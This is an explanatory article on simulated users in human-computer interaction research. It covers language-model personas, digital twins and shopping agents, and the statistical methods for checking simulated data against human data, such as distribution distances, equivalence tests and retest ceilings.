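# Simulated Users in Human-Computer Interaction Research: Validity and Comparison with Human Data

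## What simulated users are and what they are used for

A simulated user is any model that produces behaviour or answers in place of a person using a product. Researchers in human-computer interaction have built such models for decades. Early models calculated how people see, think and move. Most of the recent ones are large language models instructed to answer, click or shop as a particular kind of person would.

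A team that must choose between two product page designs by Friday might have no time to recruit participants. It could instead use a tool that shows both pages to a hundred simulated participants and reports which page did better. Such constraints are common. *The Use of Large Language Models in HCI* (Salminen, Amin et al., 2025) cites an industry report in which 64% of teams working on user experience (UX) were short of time, 46% were short of money and 31% had trouble finding participants. Whether the team should act on the tool's result depends on how the tool creates its simulated participants and how serious the consequences of a wrong choice would be.

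### What user research measures

A design team testing with people can choose among several methods, which measure different things. In a usability test, participants attempt tasks with the design while a researcher watches where they get stuck and how long they take. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) describes first-click testing as a simpler method, in which participants see a still image and are asked where they would click to do a task. In a preference test, participants see two designs and say which they prefer and why, so the test records opinions, sometimes about pages they haven't really used.

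An A/B test randomly assigns live visitors to one of two versions of a design and compares what they do, such as how many buy. This is the most direct measure of a design's effect on behaviour, but it shows little about why the effect occurs, and it is slow. Six practitioners interviewed for *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) said that going from an idea to a launch decision typically takes from three months to more than a year.

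Researchers use surveys to ask many people fixed questions and estimate how common an attitude or a reported habit is. In interviews, a few people talk at length, so researchers can learn about circumstances they had not thought to ask about. A simulation can do well at one kind of research and badly at another. For example, it can match the average answer to a survey question without being able to predict where someone looks on a crowded page.

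### How a simulated user produces a response

Model-based users compute behaviour from an explicit theory. GOMS, one of the oldest, breaks a task into small mental and physical steps and adds up the time each takes. ACT-R also models memory, attention and learning. Experts wrote the rules of these models by hand. A newer approach, which *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) credits to Oulasvirta and colleagues, assumes that users do the best they can within their limits, and approximates the resulting behaviour with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). Biomechanical models simulate the body, and *Mind & Motion* (Fleig and Fischer, 2025) describes their use in predicting effort, fatigue and discomfort.

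A model-based user usually outputs a number, such as task time or success rate. *SIM2VR* (2024) lists typing, menu selection and multitasking among the activities that researchers have modelled. A model-based user needs laboratory measurements of people to set its parameters and a specialist to describe the task, but it needs no data on the product under test. Lu, Hsu and colleagues say that such models transfer poorly to open-ended activities like shopping.

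A language model generates synthetic participants, and the simplest kind needs no human data beyond the model's training text. The researcher writes a description of a person, called a persona prompt, and the model generates a probable reply given that description and the question. Lewis and Sauro, in *What Are the Different Types of Synthetic Users?*, rank these users by how much human data they draw on. The lowest level uses only a role, such as "You are a world-class Python programmer". The next levels use demographic details, then a paragraph of biography, then a company's own interviews, support logs or survey results. Without such company data, the prompt contains nothing about how these users behave on the kind of page being studied, so the model has to rely on its training text for that.

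When a hundred persona prompts are run one at a time, each tends to return the model's most typical answer, so the answers differ much less than people's would. This is known as variance collapse. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found separate agents converging on one default in this way, more severely in some scenarios than in others. A mega-persona is an attempt to avoid this by describing the whole population in one prompt and asking for the distribution of its answers. Gerosa, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Serve as a Substitute for Human Subjects in Software Engineering Research?*, did this for 242 contributors to open-source software. Their prompt gave percentages for gender, age, experience, region and pay, and GPT-4 returned the share of contributors choosing each option. The method needs population statistics, and because it returns only percentages,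 a designer cannot use it to follow an individual's path through a website.

A digital twin simulates one real person. Its prompt contains that person's interview or earlier answers, which the model uses to predict how they would respond to something new. Someone must therefore recruit and question the person first, so any savings come in later studies. Lewis and Sauro consider it an open question how accurate twins are in real deployments.

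These synthetic participants can all work by answering questions, but other simulated users operate a live website. *SimGym*, by Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) of Shopify, presents a system in which the model receives a screenshot of the page and a structured list of its buttons, links and headings, together with a persona, a shopping goal and a record of the session so far. The model returns one action, a browser controller carries it out, and the model then receives the new page. The loop runs until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on steps or time. Some systems invent their personas. AGENT A/B, for example, generates them from a target demographic mix and an example persona. SimGym bases its personas on each shop's own click records. Its pipeline sorts the records into five clusters of sessions and turns them into buyers with scores for traits such as price sensitivity and readiness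 to explore.

The approach that needs the most data is fine-tuning on behaviour logs, which trains the model further on records of what people did so that it learns to predict the next action in a session. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions containing 230,965 actions by 3,526 users. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba and several universities, argue against matching each logged action in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, because real browsing includes many accidents, such as scrolling too far and going back. After an initial round of imitation, they reward their simulator for whole sessions that contain about as many clicks and purchases as the real ones, in similar product categories.

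Tang and colleagues also distinguish agents that complete tasks on a website from agents that simulate its users. An ordinary web agent should find the item and buy it, whereas a simulated shopper should hesitate and compare products where people do, even though this would count as failure in an ordinary agent. Learning this behaviour requires logs of real users, which a new product does not have. Kuric and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their tests, reasoning that a simulation loses its purpose if a team must first collect the human data.

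### How much rests on the result

The least demanding use of simulated users is rehearsing a study. A researcher runs a questionnaire or task script past synthetic participants to catch ambiguous wording or a broken branch. Human participants then take part, so any mistake surfaces soon. User Interviews, a firm that recruits human research participants, surveyed 150 researchers in May 2026 for *The State of Synthetic Users*. Designing surveys and screeners (the questionnaires that select participants) was the most widely accepted use, at 46%.

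Finding candidate problems is a somewhat more demanding use of simulated users. Agents work through a design and give the team a list of possible problems, as in UXAgent, a system for simulated usability testing. Someone can check each item against the page, so false alarms mostly just waste time. Missed problems are more serious, because a short list could mean either that the page is good or that the agents failed to detect its problems.

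Simulated users can be used to choose between designs. Unless a human test follows, the simulation's result decides which design goes into the product. The simulation therefore has to lead to the same choice of design as people's preferences would, which is called decision agreement, but it need not reproduce purchase rates exactly. AGENT A/B and SimGym are both intended for this use. Both run the simulation before a live test, where it can help a team decide which variants to test with real traffic.

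In the most demanding use, simulated users replace participants and become a team's only evidence about users. Salminen and colleagues recommend this use least, because user research investigates real experience and often produces unexpected findings. Practitioners seem to agree. In *Synthetic Users in 2026*, the consultancy Development Corporate's re-tabulation of the User Interviews data, one respondent in 150 accepted simulated users as a standalone tool, while 41% saw them as a preliminary step before human research.

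A result produced for one purpose can end up being used for another. Salminen and colleagues point out that nobody controls what information a designer remembers, and that people may eventually forget the users were fictitious. An invented complaint from a rehearsal could then influence a decision months later. Salminen and colleagues tentatively advise using simulated users only to pilot studies of well-known products with fairly uniform users, and not for novel products or marginalised groups.

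### Validity

Fidelity is how closely simulated data match human data on a stated measure, for a stated task and population. Validity is whether a conclusion drawn from the data is justified. Studies of real people can also lack validity.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Some of the first-click tasks that Kuric and colleagues collected from companies contained the label of the correct menu item. A correct click on such a task may show only that the participant matched two words, but the company wanted to know whether people understood the navigation.

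A comparison of two designs has internal validity if the designs themselves caused the observed difference. Li and colleagues compared real shoppers' behaviour under old and new shop themes, and excluded pairs in which a promotion or price change could have been the main cause of the shift in sales behaviour.

External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to other people and settings. Some practitioners interviewed for AGENT A/B said that their teams try out features on colleagues and that this feedback is biased. Running the session carefully doesn't solve this problem, because the participants still aren't customers.

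Simulated users satisfy some types of validity better than others. Their internal validity is rather good, since a team can run identical personas on both pages and change nothing else. But the experiment is still on a language model, and more runs cannot establish external validity, which is whether the result holds for shoppers. Construct validity is also doubtful when a model that has never struggled with a page rates its "ease of use". Kuric and colleagues write that language models violate essentially every type of validity, including conclusion validity, which concerns whether the statistics support the inference. That seems too strong for internal validity. They have a point about the statistics, because a hundred runs of one model are not a hundred independent people, and a significance test that treats them as such will overstate the strength of the evidence.

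### Why believable output is weak evidence

Language models learn to produce plausible text, so a synthetic participant tends to sound like a person whether or not its answers match those of the people it represents, and a convincing transcript is mainly evidence that the model writes well. Salminen and colleagues call this "convincing mimicry" and worry that designers trust the output because it is fluent.

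Radical Product's blog recounts a test by Nielsen Norman Group, a UX consultancy that sells user research. A synthetic user of online courses responded that it had completed every course and took part in the forums to meet fellow learners. Real users often left courses unfinished and avoided the forums, which they found "contrived". Nothing in the synthetic answer showed that it was unrealistic, so the problem became clear only through comparison with the real users' answers.

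Lu, Huang and colleagues distinguish believability, meaning how human the behaviour feels to an observer, from accuracy, meaning how closely it matches what a person did. Among models from early 2025 and before, the best one working from a prompt alone correctly predicted 11.86% of shoppers' next actions, and a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on click logs reached 17.26%. These figures measure fidelity, unlike an observer's impression of realism, but the low scores need careful interpretation because shoppers are hard to predict. Even a perfect imitation of the whole population would often miss one person's next click.

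Adding detail to simulated users may widen the gap between how believable they seem and how closely they match human behavior. Kuric and colleagues found that personas and step-by-step reasoning made the output of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 more believable but did not meaningfully improve its fidelity to human clicks. Plausible output also misleads researchers. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a review of social simulations built on language models, found that studies often rely on face validity, which means that the results look reasonable on inspection.

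### Who holds what, and who uses them

Vendors promote simulated users as faster and cheaper than human participants. The consulting firm EY used a simulation platform from the start-up Aaru to replicate a survey of 3,600 people about wealth, and reported strong agreement with the original results after one day of work instead of six months. In *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, Lewis and Sauro cite the UX strategist Constantine Papas, who objected that the models' training data probably included this information, so the match was hardly a prediction.

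Vendors differ in what they claim for simulated users, and even a single vendor's claims can be inconsistent. Salminen and colleagues record that the company Synthetic Users has advertised "user research without the user", yet its article *Two major papers. One shared direction* concedes that simulated users "won't replace human participants". The article bases its case partly on Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on the decisions of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur provides serious evidence about behaviour in experiments, but much weaker evidence about how people use products, such as a checkout page.

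Many of the academics and company researchers who build these systems propose them for pilot studies. Lu, Hsu and colleagues say their system does not replace testing with real users. They see some value in an early, imperfect signal because live traffic is limited, experiments have to wait for it, and many promising ideas are never tested. Gerosa and colleagues likewise say they do not aim to replace human subjects completely.

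Critics reject simulated users as a source of findings about people. Chris Chapman, a quantitative UX researcher who has worked at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, argues that survey research should not use synthetic data. The critics' main argument is that a language model recombines existing text and has no experience of the product, so it cannot reveal a need that nobody has written about. *Synthetic Participants Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 182 studies by Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, concludes that the models may be repeating their training data when their answers are most representative. It still accepts them in specific supplementary roles, so its position is closer than its tone suggests to that of researchers who would use simulated users to pilot studies.

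Lewis and Sauro found little published evidence on simulated users in UX research. Of the 12 peer-reviewed papers they identified from 2023 onwards, they classified only one as UX research. Across all 12, they tagged nine findings as encouraging and 14 as discouraging.

Estimates of adoption vary greatly with who runs the survey and who responds. Qualtrics, which sells synthetic survey responses, reports that 69% of market researchers have tried them, according to Development Corporate. In the User Interviews survey, where most respondents were UX researchers, 8% regularly used tools that generate synthetic participants and another 21% had experimented once or twice. The surveys cover different professions, and trying a tool once does not imply regular use. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results, and User Interviews recruited respondents through its own newsletter,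 product and social media. Some large firms use the method. Bain's *Synthetic Customers Earn Their Stripes* describes US Bank testing messages on synthetic audiences that stand in for wealthy households and other customer groups. Nearly 63% of the researchers in the User Interviews survey said their teams had no guidance on simulated users, which leaves each researcher to decide how far to trust the results.

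## How simulated data are compared with human data

Researchers check a simulated user by running it on a task that people have also done and comparing the results. They can compare average answers, the spread of answers, differences between groups, each person's answers, sequences of actions, or which design performs best. A simulation can match people on one of these measures but not another, so a claim that it is "90% accurate" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

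### What a simulation can match

Averages are often the easiest feature of human data to match. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested this with GPT-4.1. They gave the model the earlier answers of 1,271 people in the Baltimore area and had it answer 22 questions that were not in the previous year's survey. They registered its predictions before the new survey began, so it could not have memorised the results. The median error in a question's average was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation also ranked the questions by average in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

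In the same simulation, the distribution of answers differed significantly from the human one for 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real ones. Comparing only averages can miss this kind of error. If half of a page's users rate it 1 out of 7 and half rate it 7, a simulation in which everyone answers 4 has the right average, but a designer relying on it would think the page mediocre and not learn that users are divided over it.

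Results for groups varied too. Bafna and colleagues' simulation predicted well which questions would separate city from county residents (0.88), but very poorly which would separate conservatives from liberals (0.08), who differed little on these questions anyway. It predicted the direction of group differences better than their size. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a political poll in which simulated approval of President Trump was about four points off overall, but up to 30 points off in small subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but the pattern is plausible because errors in different groups can cancel out in the total.

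Mostly accurate answers can still distort a comparison between groups if the errors run in opposite directions for each group. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimated relationship by roughly 30%.

A digital twin has to match an individual, which is harder than matching a group. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why with a thought experiment. If someone shuffled the simulated answers to a question among the participants, the average and distribution would stay the same, but the predictions would belong to the wrong people. Agreement on averages and distributions therefore cannot show that a twin resembles its person. Of 52 empirical papers that applied such predictions, 35 had checked only averages and six had compared individuals across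 several questions.

Ahn and colleagues also found a case where improving one kind of match worsened another. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers widened the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model's ability to predict how a particular person would deviate from the average on a particular question fell by more than half.

For simulated users that operate a website, the order of actions also matters, because two sessions with the same total clicks and purchases can follow quite different routes. Researchers can show the model a real session so far and ask for the next action, as Lu, Huang and colleagues did with Amazon shoppers. They can also let the model continue from its own earlier actions, a test that Hullman and colleagues report for Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments. The second test is more demanding, because one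 wrong action changes every page that follows. If a simulation had an independent 90% chance of matching a person at each step, it would reproduce a ten-step path only 35% of the time.

Decision agreement is possible despite large errors. If a simulation overestimates the purchase rate by ten percentage points on both pages, the same page still wins. The decision can also be wrong even when the errors are small. Suppose 5.0% of people buy on page A and 5.4% on page B, while the simulation gives 5.3% and 5.2%. The errors are only 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, but a team relying on the simulation would launch the wrong page.

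Simulations seem to be bad at identifying when the right decision is to change nothing. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A team relying on such a simulation would often redesign a page for no benefit.

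Simulations can also rank effects correctly but get their sizes wrong. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 Americans from their interviews and survey answers. Across five experiments, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the human ones but were typically 4.9 times too large. Five experiments is a small sample, but an error of that size could easily make a costly redesign look worthwhile.

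Small changes in setup can alter all these results. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the demographic detail and the grouping of questions. Two psychological scales correlated at 0.26 in the human data, but the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulated versions. Versions that ranked people better on one of the scales tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the two scales. A team that tries many versions can therefore find one that matches its human data by luck, so it should fix the settings first and then test them on data it has not used.

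### Measures for clicks and choices

Suppose a first-click task has $K$ possible targets. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who click target $i$ and $q_i$ the share of simulated users who do. Kuric and colleagues used several measures to compare such shares, and these measures also work for multiple-choice answers.

First-choice agreement is the proportion of tasks in which the same target gets the most clicks from both sources. For $T$ tasks, where the bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise:

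$$A_{\text{first}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\text{top human target}_t=\text{top simulated target}_t\right]$$

Rank-order agreement is the proportion of targets that hold the same place in both rankings:

$$A_{\text{rank}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\text{human rank}_i=\text{simulated rank}_i\right]$$

Normalised entropy measures how widely the clicks spread. It is 0 when everyone clicks one target and 1 when all targets are equally popular. Targets with no clicks add nothing to the sum:

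$$H(p)=-\frac{\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i}{\log_2 K}$$

Entropy describes one source at a time, so two sources could have equal entropy while favouring different targets. Jensen-Shannon distance compares them directly. It measures how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them, $m_i=(p_i+q_i)/2$:

$$D(p,q)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

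The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no target in common.

The chi-square test asks whether the two sets of clicks differ by more than chance would usually produce. $O$ is the number of clicks on a target from one source, and $E$ is the number expected if both sources followed the same distribution. The sum runs over every target in both sources:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

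The following example has 100 clicks from each source.

| Target | People | Simulated users | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| B | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| C | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 5% |

Target A comes first in both columns, so first-choice agreement is perfect. Rank-order agreement is 1 if the analyst breaks the simulation's tie between B and C to match the human order, and 0.5 otherwise.

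The entropy of the human clicks is 1.74 bits, which is 0.87 of the 2-bit maximum for four targets. The entropy of the simulated clicks is 0.57 bits, or 0.28 of the maximum. The two sums in the Jensen-Shannon formula are 0.129 and 0.197. Their average is 0.163, and the square root of that average gives a distance of 0.40. Chi-square is 39.8, far above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level with four targets.

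If A is the correct target, the simulation suggests that nine in ten users will choose it, but only half of real users do. The designer would miss that a quarter of people choose B, perhaps because its label is misleading, and that one in ten choose D, which no simulated user clicked. Finding these wrong clicks is usually the reason for running the test. In Kuric and colleagues' data, the top choice matched in 71% of tasks, but the distributions differed significantly in 53%, and average rank-order agreement was only 0.16.

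Jensen-Shannon distance ignores any order among the options. That suits click targets, but on a rating scale it treats a shift from 4 to 5 the same as a shift from 1 to 5. Cummins instead used Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. For simulated users that test AI assistants, researchers also use scores such as the User-Sim Index and calibration error.

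### Correlation and error

For ratings and other numbers, researchers usually report a correlation or an average error. With $x_i$ as the human values and $y_i$ as the simulated ones:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2\sum_i(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|x_i-y_i|$$

Correlation measures how closely simulated and human values rise and fall together, and mean absolute error (MAE) measures how far apart they are on average. Suppose people give five pages average ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the simulation gives 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the MAE is 1 point, and the worst page looks acceptable. The simulation could be used to rank the pages, but not to decide whether any of them meets a standard.

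Simulated users can have a low average error and still predict differences between people poorly. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, while answers picked at random scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, so adding that information raised accuracy by only 0.014. The correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20.

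The correlation also depends on whether it is computed across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues computed it across people for each outcome, which tests whether the twins capture differences between people. Computing it across questions for each person gives much higher numbers, because some questions get high answers from almost everyone. Ahn and colleagues removed this effect by first subtracting each question's average answer. The simulations then explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the remaining variation in four datasets. In all four, predicting each participant's answer from the average of the other participants' answers was more accurate than using the language model.

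### The human ceiling

People differ from one another and change their own answers, so even a perfect simulation would not match a human dataset exactly. For individuals, researchers estimate the ceiling by asking the same people the same questions again. Many then report the simulation's accuracy as a fraction of the people's own consistency:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{simulation}}}{A_{\text{retest}}}$$

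In the 2026 revision of their paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues report that participants repeated 79.5% of their answers to a long-running US attitude survey after two weeks. Simulations built from interviews and surveys matched 72.8%, for a relative accuracy of 0.92. But always choosing the sample's most common answer matched 59.3%, which already gives 0.75. A fairer score subtracts that baseline from both numbers:

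$$\frac{72.8-59.3}{79.5-59.3}=0.67$$

By this calculation, the simulation closed two thirds of the gap between a generic guess and a person's own consistency, which is still a strong result. Simulations built only from demographics matched 60.4% of answers, a relative accuracy of 0.76, but closed only 5% of that gap.

The choice of formula can greatly change how accurate simulated users appear. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building simulated twins of about 2,000 people, has a retest accuracy of 81.72%. Peng and colleagues cite a relative accuracy of 88% for its twins. When Ahn and colleagues removed the question averages and measured only the differences between people, the twins reached about 9% of the retest ceiling.

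For averages, distributions and group differences, a team can estimate the ceiling from a single human sample. It randomly splits the participants in half, compares the halves on the chosen measure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The median shows how well one group of people predicts another, and the range shows how much this varies by chance. In the click example, two groups of 100 people with the same underlying habits would typically be about 0.10 apart in Jensen-Shannon distance, so the simulation's 0.40 is clearly a poor match. With 20 people in each group, the human distance would rise to around 0.2.

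Bafna and colleagues interpreted their simulation's rank correlations by comparing them with the correlation between two halves of the human data. For the averages, the halves correlated at 0.98 and the simulation reached 0.71, so it had real room for improvement. For differences between city and county residents, the halves correlated at 0.88 and the simulation correlated with one half at 0.82, which is close to the ceiling. For differences between conservatives and liberals, the halves correlated at only 0.35, so there was hardly a stable human pattern to predict.

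Half a sample is noisier than the whole, so the split understates how well two full samples would agree. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) corrects for this with the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of a full sample from the correlation between its halves, raises a split-half correlation of 0.55 to 0.71. A simulation's correlation with human data can in principle exceed 0.71, because a second human sample contains noise that a consistent model need not have. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the correlation between model and people by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a perfectly consistent model and a human reliability of 0.71, the highest possible correlation before correction is the square root of 0.71, or 0.84.

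When a human sample is small, the agreement between its halves is too low to be a useful benchmark for simulations. When Cummins split the 85 participants in half, the correlation between the two scales typically differed by 0.24 between the halves. The simulations' error was 0.26. They look almost as good as people mostly because correlations vary so much between groups of about 42.

### Significant differences and equivalence

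A chi-square result depends too much on sample size to serve as a measure of a simulation's quality. With equal samples and fixed percentages, chi-square grows in proportion to the number of responses. In the click example, it is about 0.4 times the number from each source, so the same large difference would not be significant with fewer than 20 from each, and the test is unreliable with counts that small anyway. With large samples, even small differences can become significant. A simulation that gave 45%, 27%, 17% and 11% would be close enough for most design purposes, but chi-square would be 0.5 with 100 responses from each source and 10.3 with 2,000, which is significant.

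A non-significant result means that the data could not rule out a match, not that a match exists. The 47% of tasks in which Kuric and colleagues found no significant difference therefore include an unknown number of real mismatches.

A team usually wants to know whether the simulation is close enough, and an equivalence test addresses that. Before seeing the data, the team sets a margin $\delta$, the largest error it could tolerate. It then performs two one-sided tests, known as TOST. One tries to rule out that the simulation is too high by at least $\delta$, and the other that it is too low by at least $\delta$. At the usual 5% level, the simulation passes if

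$$|\hat{q}-\hat{p}|+1.645\sqrt{SE_{\text{sim}}^2+SE_{\text{human}}^2}<\delta$$

where $\hat{q}$ and $\hat{p}$ are the simulated and human results and $SE$ is the standard error of each. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the margin.

Suppose 70% of people and 66% of simulated users complete a task, and the team can tolerate a difference of up to ten percentage points. With 100 of each, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +7 points, so the simulation fails because the interval extends beyond the ten-point limit. With 500 of each, the interval runs from about −9 to +1 points, which is within the limit, so the simulation passes. An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference at either sample size.

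Adding simulated users helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the human result. With 100 people in this example, no number of simulated users could establish equivalence within 7.5 points. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate that comparing the effect of a change requires more than about 540 people per version for a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 136 for a margin of 0.2. Validating a simulation may therefore require an expensive human study, even if the simulation itself costs little to run.

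Researchers choose margins in different ways. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests 0.05 for standardised effects, which would require more than 2,000 people per version by Shao and colleagues' formula. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin as a fraction of the variation between human annotators. This accounts for how much people differ, but if they differ a lot, the margin could allow an error large enough to reverse a decision. Shao and colleagues base the margin on the intended use, which seems best for design work. For example, if a team would launch a new page only for a gain of two points, a margin of five points is too wide.

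A simulation that always predicts "no effect" will pass an equivalence test of effects if the design change has little effect on people. Shao and colleagues tested GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments, using a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed 58 times, but a constant prediction of zero would also have passed in 42 of those. The other 16 passes are better evidence, because a simulation that did not respond to the treatments would have produced only about 1.6 such passes. Shao and colleagues recommend reporting with every pass whether "no effect" would have passed too.

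### Judges, experts and stated reasons

Some researchers count a simulation as successful if people can't tell its answers from human ones, but people can miss real differences. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of answers to questions about characters in short stories, one from a human and one from GPT-5, and asked them to pick the human answer. They did only slightly better than guessing. A simple statistical classifier separated the two sources with 92.5% accuracy, using features such as punctuation and typing errors, and GPT-5 also did much better at the task than people.

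Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found that classifiers could detect social media replies by nine open models with 70–80% accuracy, even after the researchers had tuned the models to sound human. Making the replies harder to detect also moved their meaning further from what the real users had written. The models were mostly small and are now old, so detection rates may have changed, but the same trade-off could affect any simulation.

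The result also depends on who judges. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, simulated a volunteer from ten years of private messages. Five strangers ranked one simulation's replies above the volunteer's own, while seven friends most often ranked the real replies first. The evidence is weak because the study had only one volunteer and twelve judges. Still, a product team reading synthetic interviews is in a similar position to the strangers, since it has never met the people being simulated.

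Judging answers one pair at a time can reward variance collapse. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that a model trying to fool judges should always give its most human-like answer. Each reply would look convincing, but a hundred replies would lack the variety found among a hundred people. This matters more once developers train on such judgments. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) scores simulators partly on whether a language model mistakes their reply for the real user's, although it also measures similarity to what the user wrote. A simulated user can also fail an indistinguishability test and still match people in other ways. For example, one that never makes typing errors is easy to spot but might still click where people click.

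Expert impressions have similar limits. An experienced researcher can notice absurd answers, but a model trained on published research will tend to produce what experts expect, even where real users would have surprised them. Experts also seem to be poor judges of simulation quality. In the study by Peng and colleagues, experts' forecasts of how well the digital twins would perform were generally wrong.

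A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence too. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' written reasoning left out parts of the prompt that had affected their answers. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its judgments. In Kuric and colleagues' first-click tests, GPT's explanation described deciding between two targets, which were just the top two in its own simulated click counts. Such explanations can still suggest something to test. In the Centaur study, researchers turned one model's explanation into a new cognitive model and checked how well it predicted people's choices. On a smaller scale, if simulated users' explanations point to a confusing label, a design team could change the label and see whether real people click differently.

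## Users modelled from theories of cognition and movement

Some model-based users are simple enough to run on paper by adding up the times of a task's steps. Newer ones have to be trained on the task in a computer simulation. Researchers can check both kinds directly against people using a stopwatch or a motion tracker.

### The keystroke-level model

Card, Moran and Newell introduced the keystroke-level model in 1980. It predicts how long an experienced user will take to do a routine task without making mistakes. The analyst describes the task as a sequence of operators, which are small actions with standard times. The values below come from Kieras's (1993) guide to the method, *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*.

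| Operator | Action | Standard time |
|---|---|---|
| K | Press a key | 0.28 s for an average typist, 0.12 s for an expert |
| P | Point at something with the mouse | 1.1 s |
| B | Press or release the mouse button | 0.1 s |
| H | Move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| M | Do a routine mental act, such as finding an icon | 1.2 s |
| W | Wait for the system | Depends on the system |

The pointing time is an average. It usually lies between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds, and an analyst who needs more precision can use Fitts's law, an old and well-supported finding about aimed movements:

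$$T=a+b\log_2\frac{2D}{S}$$

Here $D$ is the distance to the target, $S$ is the target's size, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to people's movements. Targets that are farther away or smaller take longer to reach.

Kieras works through a small design question. Macintosh users at the time deleted a file by dragging its icon to a trash can. Would a Delete command in the File menu be faster? To drag the file, the user points to it, presses the button, moves to the trash can, releases the button and points back to the original window. To use the menu, the user points to the file, clicks, points to the menu, presses the button, moves to Delete, releases the button and points back to the window. Counting only physical actions:

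$$T_{\text{drag}}=3P+2B=3.5\text{ s}\qquad T_{\text{menu}}=4P+4B=4.8\text{ s}$$

The new menu command is 1.3 seconds slower than dragging, mostly because it needs one more mouse movement. But if a window covers the trash can, dragging takes 6.3 seconds and the menu command is faster. A keyboard shortcut would take 2.66 seconds, even if the user has to move a hand to the keyboard and back. The right choice depends on how often windows cover the trash can and how often people delete files, and the model cannot be used to estimate either frequency.

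Mental operators are harder to count than mouse movements. For dragging a file to the trash, Kieras gives an experienced user two, one for deciding to delete the file and one for finding it, which brings the total to 5.9 seconds. A new user also has to find the trash can and check that each step worked, which raises the count to seven mental operators and the total to 11.9 seconds at the standard times (the guide prints 12.6, apparently an arithmetic error). Kieras says that placing these operators is the hardest part of the method and advises analysts to follow the same rules for every design they compare. A questionable rule will then often add about the same time to each design and leave their ranking unchanged.

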